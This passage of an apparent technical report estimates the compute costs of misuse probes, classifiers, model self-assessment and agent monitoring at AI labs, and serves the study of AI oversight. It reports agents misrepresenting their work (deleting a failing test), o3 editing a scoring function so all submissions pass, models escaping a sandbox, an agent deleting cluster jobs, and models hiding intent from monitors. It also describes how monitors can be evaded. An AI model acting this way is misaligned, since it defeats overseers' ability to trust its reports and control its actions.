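| Linear probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1%* | worse than the smallest, which adds 0.6% |
| Linear probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | between those that add 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | between those that add 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25%* | about the same as one that adds 25% |

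The starred figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. The 0.1% figure for a probe is far higher than the dot product requires.

A retrained copy of the last layer runs as a branch alongside the original. It receives the same activations and completes a sentence with "harmful" or "not". The original layer still produces the reply, so the main model's behaviour doesn't change. In a model with 80 equal layers, the copy would add 1.25% to the FLOPs, and the added question accounts for the rest of the extra compute. A dedicated classifier with 1.25% of the main model's parameters would take as much compute as the copy, but would have to interpret the text from scratch.

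Accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of retrained final layers rose from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. A version with 16 retrained layers out of 80 would add 20% to the compute.

These comparisons may slightly overstate how well the low-compute methods perform. Cunningham and colleagues note that the small dedicated classifiers would have improved with more training. The red-teamers were also attacking a different system and didn't know about the probes, so the test doesn't show how well the probes work against someone trying to fool them.

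A probe can be less accurate than a large classifier if it only selects which inputs the large classifier checks. Using a probe or a single retrained layer as the first stage, followed by a classifier as big as the main model, cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing accuracy. The production system in Constitutional Classifiers++ has the same two-stage structure and an overhead of about 1%.

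### Why long inputs cause trouble

The probe that averages over all tokens did badly because a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.01, too low to be flagged at any sensible threshold. The moving-average probe updates its value at each token by averaging the new token's score with the previous value, and reports the highest value it reaches. After the ten harmful tokens, the value is 0.999.

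Taking the highest value creates the opposite problem, because a longer text has more places where a harmless token can score high by accident. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran into both problems. They trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the probes with Gemini models that read and classified the prompts. For the long-prompt tests, they surrounded ordinary or harmful requests with whole code repositories, and the ordinary prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

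| Grader | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
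| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. One trained only on short prompts spread its attention too thinly over long ones. Training it on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. At a width of 10,000, the activations of a million-token prompt take up 20 gigabytes for a single layer, and the full set wouldn't fit in the chips' fast memory.

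The rolling attention probe avoids the compute of training on long prompts, since Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short ones. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and reports the highest average. This makes a single stray token less likely to cause a false alarm, and harmless tokens elsewhere in the prompt, even a million of them, don't lower an attack's score. Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best design reached a weighted error of 2.53%, also without long training prompts.

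The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the moving-average probe ranks last here despite missing so few attacks. By this measure, the rolling probe comes close to Flash with less than one ten-thousandth of the compute. For a developer more worried about missed attacks, the gap is wider on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, of which the rolling probe missed twice as many as Flash. But on a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%.

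The two graders can be combined in a cascade, where the probe sends Flash only the cases it is unsure about. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone while using roughly a fiftieth of the compute, and sending Flash about 8% of prompts lowered the error further. The error bars overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini.

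### Asking the model after it answers

A probe detects only what its training labels describe. Self-assessment, which Zhang and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in October 2026, uses the whole main model as the grader. After each reply, the system adds a short hidden instruction to the conversation, and Claude writes a compact assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused. The assessment can also include a one-sentence explanation.

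The saving comes from the KV cache, which still holds the whole conversation right after a reply, so the model processes only the instruction and the assessment. Suppose a user's message and attached text come to 2,000 new tokens and the reply has 600. If the instruction takes 40 tokens and the assessment 10, the main model processes 50 tokens on top of 2,600, or 1.9% more. Without the cache, it would have to reread the exchange, and the overhead would be 102%, the same as using a second model of the same size.

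Each reply adds the same 50 tokens, so the overhead depends on the length of the exchange. For a 50-token question with a 150-token answer, it would be 25%. For the average Claude.ai exchange in the first Constitutional Classifiers study, which had almost 20,000 tokens, it would be 0.25% if the main model read all of them from scratch. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the method from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the measured overhead on production traffic below 2%, with about ten output tokens per assessment, which is hardly enough for a written explanation. In the section's earlier example, adding a 30-token sentence would raise the FLOP overhead to 3.1% and the increase in tokens the model has to write from 1.7% to 6.7%.

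The instruction can be short because Claude learned the task in training. According to 凤凰网, the stronger Claude Mythos Preview read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments, and Anthropic trained Claude to imitate them. The training error was calculated only on the assessments, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded assessments with the right format, category and priority. This is also label distillation, but the student is the main model.

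With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless conversations were flagged, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had marked as possibly harmful. For high-priority conversations, the share was 94%. Like the scores of distilled classifiers, these figures measure only agreement with another model.

Self-assessment needs a capable main model. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of misuse and the largest 96% at the same false positive rate. A developer with a small main model would probably do better with a probe or a separate classifier. Detection of cyberattacks hardly fell when the researchers removed all examples of them from the training data, and the same was true of financial fraud.

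### Using the flags

A 1% false positive rate is too high for refusing requests, because harmful conversations are so rare that nearly all flags would be false alarms.

Anthropic deals with this through a system that groups the flags by organisation every night and passes accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. If false alarms were independent, an ordinary account with 20 conversations would have a 0.1% chance of three or more flags, while an account with 20 harmful conversations would typically get about 16. But false alarms aren't independent, since a security researcher may trigger them all day. For such users, an administrator can state in the hidden instruction which work is authorised.

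Since June, Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other tools had missed. According to 凤凰网, one API customer had more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic reported the case to the US clearing house for such cases. In September, the method's flags led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

Self-assessment did much worse at blocking attacks in real time, lowering attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who is blocked learns that the wording failed and can try another. Flagging silently avoids giving this feedback, but the attacker still receives the reply. Self-assessment therefore can't replace a classifier that stops dangerous instructions before anyone reads them.

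### The drawbacks of depending on the main model

A probe works only on the activations of the model it was trained on, so every new model needs new probes. This takes little compute. Running the 100-billion-parameter main model over 70,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, or about $27 of H100 time, and the labels can be reused. Choosing new thresholds and paying red-teamers to test the result costs far more. A separate classifier can stay in place when the main model changes, although its developer should still test it on the new model's replies.

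Only someone who controls the model's servers can read its activations, so a company that uses the model through an API can't add its own probe, and an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download one and read its activations, but anyone who does so can also remove the probe.

Probes also provide very little explanation. A reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.93 which sentence caused it or what the user seemed to want. Developers address this by sending flagged text to a language model, which can produce an explanation with its verdict. In a cascade, that model processes only a small part of the traffic. Self-assessment already provides the type of harm.

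The most serious objection is that self-assessment isn't independent of the model it checks. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small moderation model may understand less, but a jailbreak that worked on the main model hasn't also worked on it. Self-assessment has to detect the jailbreak with the same weights it has just worked on. It also inherits the blind spots of the model used to train it. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar worry about probes, which are part of the model under attack.

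Developers can reasonably defend using self-assessment to detect user misuse, because a model can comply with a request and still recognise it as harmful when asked, and Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several. The defence is weaker when the problem is the model's own behaviour. Self-assessment has caught Claude taking actions that users hadn't authorised, but a model that deceives its users could also lie in its assessment.

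Probes may be more useful there, because they don't depend on what the model reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that monitoring internal activations is becoming more urgent as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

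Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating, and describes its probes as efficient enough to detect it in real time and at scale. The company sells interpretability tools and is describing its own technology, but the efficiency claim is easy to believe. Running the 2-million-FLOP probe from earlier over a 100,000-token agent transcript takes as much arithmetic as the main model uses on one token. The probe's efficiency doesn't settle the harder question of whether the signal survives in a model that has trained against such a probe.

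O'Shei expects companies to keep both self-checks and independent controls. The benefit of using both depends on how often they miss the same conversations. For example, if self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations and a separate classifier misses 20%, the two together would miss 4.4% when their errors are unrelated, but 20% when self-assessment also misses everything the classifier misses. Anthropic found misuse that its classifiers had missed, so the overlap is not complete, at least for those kinds of misuse.

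## What does it cost to grade and monitor agents in training and in use?

An agent works on a task by running a command or opening a web page, reading the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The formulas for checking a chat also apply to an agent, but an agent's records are much longer, and a grader often has to compare distant parts of a record to see that something went wrong.

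### Why agents take more compute to check

Much of an agent's record is text the agent didn't write. Each tool call, a request for other software to do something, returns a result such as a web page, a file or an error log. A grader may need that result to judge the agent's next action. For example, the same command to delete a folder is harmless if the agent created the folder ten minutes earlier and serious if the folder belongs to someone else.

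Agents' own summaries are a poor substitute for the full record, because a grader that reads only the summary can miss misrepresented success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them. One agent reported in its closing summary that it had converted a set of tests to a new format, but its reasoning shows that it had deleted one of them, which was failing.

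A developer who wants to stop a harmful action has to check it before the agent carries it out. If an agent works for 100 steps of 500 tokens each, its full record is 50,000 tokens long. A monitor that rereads everything so far at each step processes about 2.5 million tokens, 50 times the length of the record. With a KV cache, the monitor processes each token only once, for a total of 50,000, but the agent still has to wait for 100 verdicts.

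OpenAI reduces the number of checks by running its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can work without approval. A separate reviewing agent checks only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

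At that rate, the 100-step agent would need about seven reviews. If the reviewer reread the whole record each time, it would process about 180,000 tokens in total, under four times the record's length. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions vary with the task and the sandbox's settings. The saving also depends on drawing the boundary in the right place, because this reviewer never sees what happens inside it.

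### Two graders for one rollout

In reinforcement learning, a developer may need two graders for the same rollout. A reward grader scores how well the agent did the task, and training uses that score to update the model. A monitor checks for misbehaviour and alerts the people running the training.

A rollout can get a high score by cheating. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model was given a programming-contest problem. The model found that it shared a code library with the scoring program, and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. All the AI auditors that reviewed the record for the paper identified this as cheating.

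Combining the two graders and subtracting points for every alert would train the model to avoid alerts, which it can do either by stopping its misbehaviour or by hiding it. Earlier OpenAI research, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, found that monitoring a model's reasoning can cause it to hide its intent. Anthropic faced the same problem in 2026, when it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

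Using separate models for grading and monitoring usually means processing each rollout twice. One model could instead process the rollout once and use its cache to produce both a grade and a monitoring judgment, with only the grade affecting the reward. This saves nearly half the compute, but the agent is learning to write records that the model grades highly, and a monitor with the same weights may also judge those records favorably.

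### The cost of a reward grader

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter main model produces a 50,000-token rollout, writing 20,000 tokens and reading the other 30,000 from its tools. With a cache, it processes each token once, for a total of 10^16 FLOPs. The table compares this with the compute used by a grader that reads the rollout once. The GPU times are based on the earlier assumptions of 40% utilisation for reading and 5% for writing.

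| Grader | FLOPs, score only | FLOPs, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning | GPU time, score only | GPU time, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 2% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 100 billion parameters | 100% | 104% | 26% | 35% |

A grader the same size as the agent uses about as many FLOPs but only about a quarter of the GPU time, because it only reads the text that the agent had to generate. The grader's written reasoning adds little to its FLOPs, since it writes only 2,000 tokens and reads 50,000. The reasoning adds much more to its GPU time, and a grader that wrote 10,000 tokens would use 68% as much GPU time as the agent.

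The 2% overhead for the small grader is too low for a record of this length. By the fuller formula from the first section, attention adds about 42% to the FLOPs of a main model 10,000 numbers wide and about 167% to those of a grader 2,500 wide, which raises the grader's overhead to nearly 4%. The correction would be smaller for models that limit how far back each token can attend.

These percentages compare grading with producing the rollout. Training on the rollout takes another 3 × 10^16 FLOPs, so the equal-sized grader adds 25% to the combined compute for producing the rollout and training on it, and the small grader adds 0.5%. A developer who discards many rollouts without training on them saves the training compute but still uses compute to grade them.

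Reward graders often work from a rubric, a list of criteria that the result should meet. If a grader the same size as the agent reads the rollout once and writes 50 tokens on each of 20 criteria, the answers add 2% to the grader's FLOPs. Rereading the rollout for each criterion would instead take 20 times as many FLOPs as the agent used.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI test in which agents try to reproduce the results of AI research papers. A 12-hour attempt at one paper by an agent based on the model o1 cost about $400 in API charges. Grading the attempt against a detailed rubric with a smaller model, o3-mini, cost another $66, or 16.5% as much. This was an evaluation, but a developer who trained agents on such tasks would have to pay for the same kind of grading on every rollout.

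For a fixed amount of GPU time, more grading means fewer rollouts. The time needed for 1,000 ungraded rollouts is enough for about 993 graded ones if the small grader writes out its reasoning, or about 740 if the grader is the same size as the agent. Averaging three verdicts from the larger grader to reduce noise lowers the number to about 660 if its reading of the rollout is cached, and about 490 if it isn't.

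*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar choice for models answering reasoning problems. Compute could go to generating many solutions and taking the most common answer, or to generating fewer and having a model write out a check of each. For most practical budgets, generating more solutions was the better use of compute. Checking needed up to eight times as much compute to do equally well.

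That result applies to choosing an answer after training, and only when answers can be counted as the same or different. This kind of counting doesn't work when agents write different programs for the same task. A test suite is usually the alternative that takes less compute than a model's judgement, but o3 edited its scoring function, which shows why a developer might also want something to read the record of what the agent did.

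### OpenAI's monitoring: roughly 20% of what it covers

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. In early August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring OpenAI then introduced. Its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use of its strongest models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover all work with tools.

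The new rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the three models introduced in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, they also cover all other use with tools. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it described the monitoring of its internal development and deployment as universal, with monitors reading full records that include the model's reasoning. The evaluation group METR estimated that the monitoring could cover between 75% and 94% of agent activity by OpenAI's strongest models, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

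OpenAI estimates that monitoring overhead is roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, but says it varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. Inference compute is used to run the model rather than update its weights. If training on the rollouts in a reinforcement learning run takes three times as many FLOPs as producing them, 20% of the inference compute is 5% of the run's total.

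Outsiders also cannot work out from the estimate how much OpenAI spends. The Next Web reports that the company will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors. With a 20% overhead, monitoring a quarter of its compute would add 5% to the total. For the 100-billion-parameter main model processing a trillion agent tokens a day, a 20% overhead would cost about $28 million a year at 40% utilisation, more than the $23 million it cost to train the model.

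OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out four layers:

- Layer 0 consists of probes on the model's activations.
- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation, after which people take over.

In the August description, the probes run on every token the model writes, and each later stage uses more compute than the one before. These later stages examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft or destructive behaviour.

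OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of unflagged activity. If the probes missed 100 incidents, this sample would include only about five, but those five would reveal a gap in what the probes detect. A developer who reviewed only flagged activity might never find that gap.

The sample could also account for a sizable part of the overhead. If the reviewer were as large as the main model and read each sampled token once, the random 5% would add about 5% to the FLOPs. The remaining 15 percentage points would have to come from reviewing the flagged activity, the reviewer's written reasoning, any rereading and the investigations, since the probes themselves take too little arithmetic to matter. OpenAI has not published a breakdown, and a smaller reviewer would change these estimates.

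### What happens after an alert

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause wastes far more computing time than the monitor used to raise the alert. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, stopping a training run on 10,000 rented H100s for an hour wastes about $27,000 in rent.

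Investigating an incident can take far more compute than reading the record once. After the Hugging Face incident, METR had to review about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on the analysis and had OpenAI raise METR's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The spending works out to about $300 per transcript, including the message board analysis.

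A single reading would probably have cost much less, about $10,000 if the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens and the API charged $2.50 per million input tokens. But investigators ask new questions as they learn more, and each question can require another reading. Even so, METR warned that its AI analysts might have made errors it hadn't caught, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

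How often a developer needs to do such work depends partly on false alarms. Hall and Thompson tested several models on agent records that people had labelled. The best model caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities, while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless records.

Suppose a monitor with the second of those rates reads 10,000 sessions, and 2% of them involve serious misbehaviour, the rate that Zhang found for misrepresented success. It catches 160 of the 200 bad sessions and raises 490 false alarms. About one alert in four is correct, a much higher share than for rare misuse in chats. But investigating all 650 alerts at $300 each would cost $195,000. Having a reviewer read each flagged record again before anyone investigates would cost much less.

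Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are already very useful for estimating how common a kind of misbehaviour is. They don't think the models they tested can feasibly catch nearly every case, because false alarms multiply as the auditor becomes more sensitive.

### Can a smaller monitor save money?

OpenAI tested this by running its three GPT-5.6 models as monitors on recorded incidents. OpenAI reports these detection rates:

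| Monitor | Incidents detected | Incidents missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.6% | 20.4% |

Luna missed almost four times as many incidents as Sol, and Terra missed nearly twice as many. The comparison favours Sol because OpenAI had tuned the prompts for it. A prompt written for Luna might include more explanation and require less judgement, and further training might help Luna more than any prompt. But training added only 11.5 percentage points to the smaller safeguard model's score in OpenAI's content moderation test, and Luna would need to gain 59 points to match Sol here. Better prompts alone therefore seem unlikely to close the gap.

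The choice of incidents may also affect the detection rates, because a person or an earlier monitor had to notice each incident before OpenAI could record it. On incidents that nobody has noticed yet, the rates could be lower for all three models, and the differences between the models could be larger or smaller.

If these rates held in practice, Luna would be a poor choice as the only monitor, however little it cost. It would be an equally poor filter in front of Sol, because the four-fifths of incidents that Luna missed would never reach Sol. A developer could lower Luna's threshold so that it escalated more, but Sol would then have more to process and the saving would shrink.

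Another option is to run Luna several times on each record. Seven runs would catch about as many incidents as one run of Sol if each run had an independent 20.4% chance of catching an incident. The runs wouldn't be independent, though, because Luna will probably miss an incident that is too difficult for it every time. Each additional run also adds another chance of a false alarm.

A developer who can't afford to run Sol on all traffic could run it on a random sample. On a quarter of the traffic, Sol would catch about 20% of the incidents, the same as Luna run on everything. Luna is therefore better value only if it costs less than about a quarter as much as Sol per record. Terra is better value only if it costs less than about 80% as much as Sol, which may well be true of a model sold as a lower-cost option. This calculation ignores false alarms, and Sol could be better value even at those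 prices if the smaller models raise more of them.

Switching from Sol to Terra is therefore the most plausible way to reduce the cost. If Terra cost half as much and the reviewer accounted for most of the 20% overhead, switching would cut the overhead to a little over 10%, but the developer would miss about 37 of every 100 incidents instead of 20. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent can access. It may be acceptable for an agent that edits documents in a sealed sandbox, but probably not for one with access to a company's training cluster.

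The test also suggests that monitoring may not take relatively less compute as models improve, because recognising an agent's misbehaviour may require a monitor nearly as capable as the agent. If so, the developer can save compute mainly by having the large monitor read less, which is the purpose of OpenAI's probes.

A capable model may still be unusable as a monitor. Hall and Thompson tried to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the records when given the original prompt.

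### Anthropic's monitoring of internal use

Anthropic relies more on large models that read samples. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the monitors read. It is a security blog's account of the company's report covering February to July. Extended thinking is the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | What it reads | Share read |
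|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 | output only | all |
| Output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls by common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | input and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

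The sampling rates make more sense given how much text each monitor has to read. In the 100-step example, the agent writes 20,000 tokens, so a monitor that reads all of its output processes 40% as many tokens as the agent. A monitor that also reads input gets the whole record up to that point with each call it samples, an average of about 25,000 tokens. At a sampling rate of 25%, it would process over 12 times as many tokens as the agent, unless it could reuse a cache. This may be why Anthropic applies that rate only to impactful calls. At 0.2%, the monitor would process about 10% as many tokens as the agent.

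A low sampling rate also covers a larger share of tokens than of calls, because one sampled call near the end of a session shows the monitor nearly everything that came before. In the example, sampling 0.2% of calls would expose almost 10% of the tokens to the monitor, although four sessions in five would have no sampled call. In Anthropic's traffic from agent software, roughly half the tokens at some point reach the monitor that reads input and output.

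A second stage then removes false positives and passes about 50 records a week to researchers. If each record had 50,000 tokens, reading them in full at 250 words a minute would take 125 hours, or about a working week for three people.

According to the same blog, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. In another case, an agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

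The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI has published an overhead but not how much of its compute the monitoring covers, while Anthropic has published sampling rates, which measure coverage, but not the compute used. The 100% in Anthropic's first row also isn't equivalent to reading full records, because a monitor can read everything an agent writes without seeing the tool results needed to judge it.

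In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing measurements of its own development work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes measurements of how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, and of how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor these measurements. If Anthropic reported the compute used for monitoring separately, outsiders could compare it with OpenAI's 20%.

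## How much of the data can a developer afford to cover?

A developer with several graders sets each one's coverage separately. A probe might check every token while a large model reads one conversation in twenty, and together they can use less compute than a mid-sized classifier that reads everything. How much data the developer can cover also depends on how many flags the graders raise, because people have to review some of them.

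### What each level of coverage costs

The table gives the overhead of five graders for the 100-billion-parameter main model when it serves a trillion tokens a day. Each grader processes every token in its share of the traffic once and generates no text. The daily cost is calculated for H100s at 40% utilisation and $2.74 an hour. The probe is the 2-million-FLOP design described earlier, and the retrained layer is the one Anthropic tested, including its added question.

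| Grader | 1% coverage | 5% coverage | 20% coverage | 100% coverage | Daily cost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.00001% | 0.00005% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | $4 |
| Classifier, 2 billion parameters | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | $7,700 |
| Retrained layer | 0.04% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4.25% | $16,000 |
| Grader, 20 billion parameters | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 20% | $77,000 |
| Grader, 100 billion parameters | 1% | 5% | 20% | 100% | $384,000 |

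Running a probe on only part of the traffic saves almost no compute, so a developer who has one may as well run it on everything. Limiting coverage saves much more with the large graders. A 20% compute overhead is enough to run the 20-billion-parameter grader on all traffic or the 100-billion-parameter one on a fifth of it.

Suppose a developer runs the 2-billion-parameter classifier on all the data, then runs the largest grader on the 1% the classifier rates most suspicious and on a random 1%. The overhead is 2% + 1% + 1% = 4%, or about $15,000 a day. Written reasoning would add to this overhead, especially in GPU time.

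Factors other than compute can also keep coverage below 100%. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, less than 0.1% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. Connecting those setups to the monitor takes engineering work, so more compute wouldn't help much.

### What a random sample finds

Random sampling is a good way to measure how common a problem is. Suppose 1% of a million conversations contain a particular fault. A 5% sample has 50,000 conversations, about 500 of them faulty, and 19 times out of 20 the measured rate will be between 0.91% and 1.09%. This accuracy depends on the number of conversations in the sample and hardly at all on the share of the data it covers. A service with a billion conversations could measure the same fault equally well from 0.005% of them.

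Sampling is much worse at catching individual cases. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of including any given bad conversation. If a user has 20 bad conversations, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The chance that it includes three or more is only 8%, so a safety team that waits for three flags before acting would miss most such users. The team would do better to read the rest of a user's conversations after the first flag, which takes little compute because few users are flagged.

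These figures assume that the grader recognises every bad conversation it reads. If it misses a fifth of them, the 64% falls to 56%.

Developers need very large samples to find very rare problems. OpenAI took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, to study how well public conversations predict the failures of deployed models. It had five of its models write a new final reply to each conversation, and a grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misalignment and safety failure. If 100,000 replies from a model contain no example of some failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure's rate is below about 3 in 100,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the researchers consider risks that appear once in tens of millions of conversations hard to catch.

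A sample needs 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including a problem that occurs in one of every ten million. If each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, running the 100-billion-parameter grader on all of them would cost about $11,500. But with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would wrongly flag 30,000 conversations, and the sample would contain only three real cases on average.

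False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. If p is the true rate, s the share of harmful conversations that the grader catches and f its false positive rate,

share flagged = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the grader flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. It would flag 1.009% of the sample, compared with 1.000% if no conversation were harmful. A developer who isn't sure whether the false positive rate is 1.0% or 1.1% can't tell the two situations apart. To measure a rare harm, someone has to check the flagged conversations, or at least a random selection of them.

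### Choosing which conversations to read

A developer can find more bad conversations with the same compute by reading the ones most likely to be bad. OpenAI has a method for this called LASER, short for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively. It combines logistic classifiers, which turn a list of numbers into a probability with a simple formula, with reasoning models, to find useful data for safety evaluations. The full name suggests a loop of roughly this kind:

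1. A small model computes an embedding of every conversation.
2. A reasoning model labels a first sample.
3. A logistic classifier learns to predict those labels from the embeddings and scores all the conversations.
4. The reasoning model labels some of the high-scoring ones, the classifier trains on the new labels, and the loop repeats.

Only the first step processes all the text. With a 400-million-parameter embedding model, that step would add 0.4% to the main model's compute, or about $1,500 a day at a trillion tokens a day. The logistic classifier adds a negligible amount of compute.

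Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and the developer has enough compute to run a large grader on 50,000. A random sample of that size would include about five harmful conversations. If a classifier's 20,000 highest-scoring conversations include 60 of the harmful ones, the developer can grade all 20,000, plus a random sample of 30,000 from the rest. This would cover about 61 harmful conversations, twelve times as many, with the same amount of grading compute plus the compute needed for the embeddings.

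The gain is much smaller when the signal is weak. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT had caused the change. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. If a tenth of conversations fit this pattern, they would contain about 18% of the violations, and a developer that read only those would miss the other 82%. The developer would also need to detect the change of mood with little compute, or the search would use up the saving.

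Still, the approach found failures that nobody had written a label for. In one conversation, the assistant ended eight consecutive turns by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. Each turn looks harmless, so a classifier that checks single replies would probably pass them all. Sheahan found that GPT-5 was a better judge than o3, and o3 better than o1, while letting a judge think for longer helped less than switching to a stronger model. To find unfamiliar problems, a developer should probably run a strong model on a small share of conversations rather than a weaker one on more of them.

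A targeted sample gives the wrong overall rate if the developer just divides the number of harmful conversations found by the sample size. In the example, 61 harmful conversations out of 50,000 would give a rate of 0.12%, twelve times the true one. The developer can correct this by counting each harmful conversation from the random part about 33 times, because that part covers one in 33 of the lower-scoring conversations. The corrected estimate is right on average but very noisy, since one more or one fewer harmful conversation in the random part changes it by a third.

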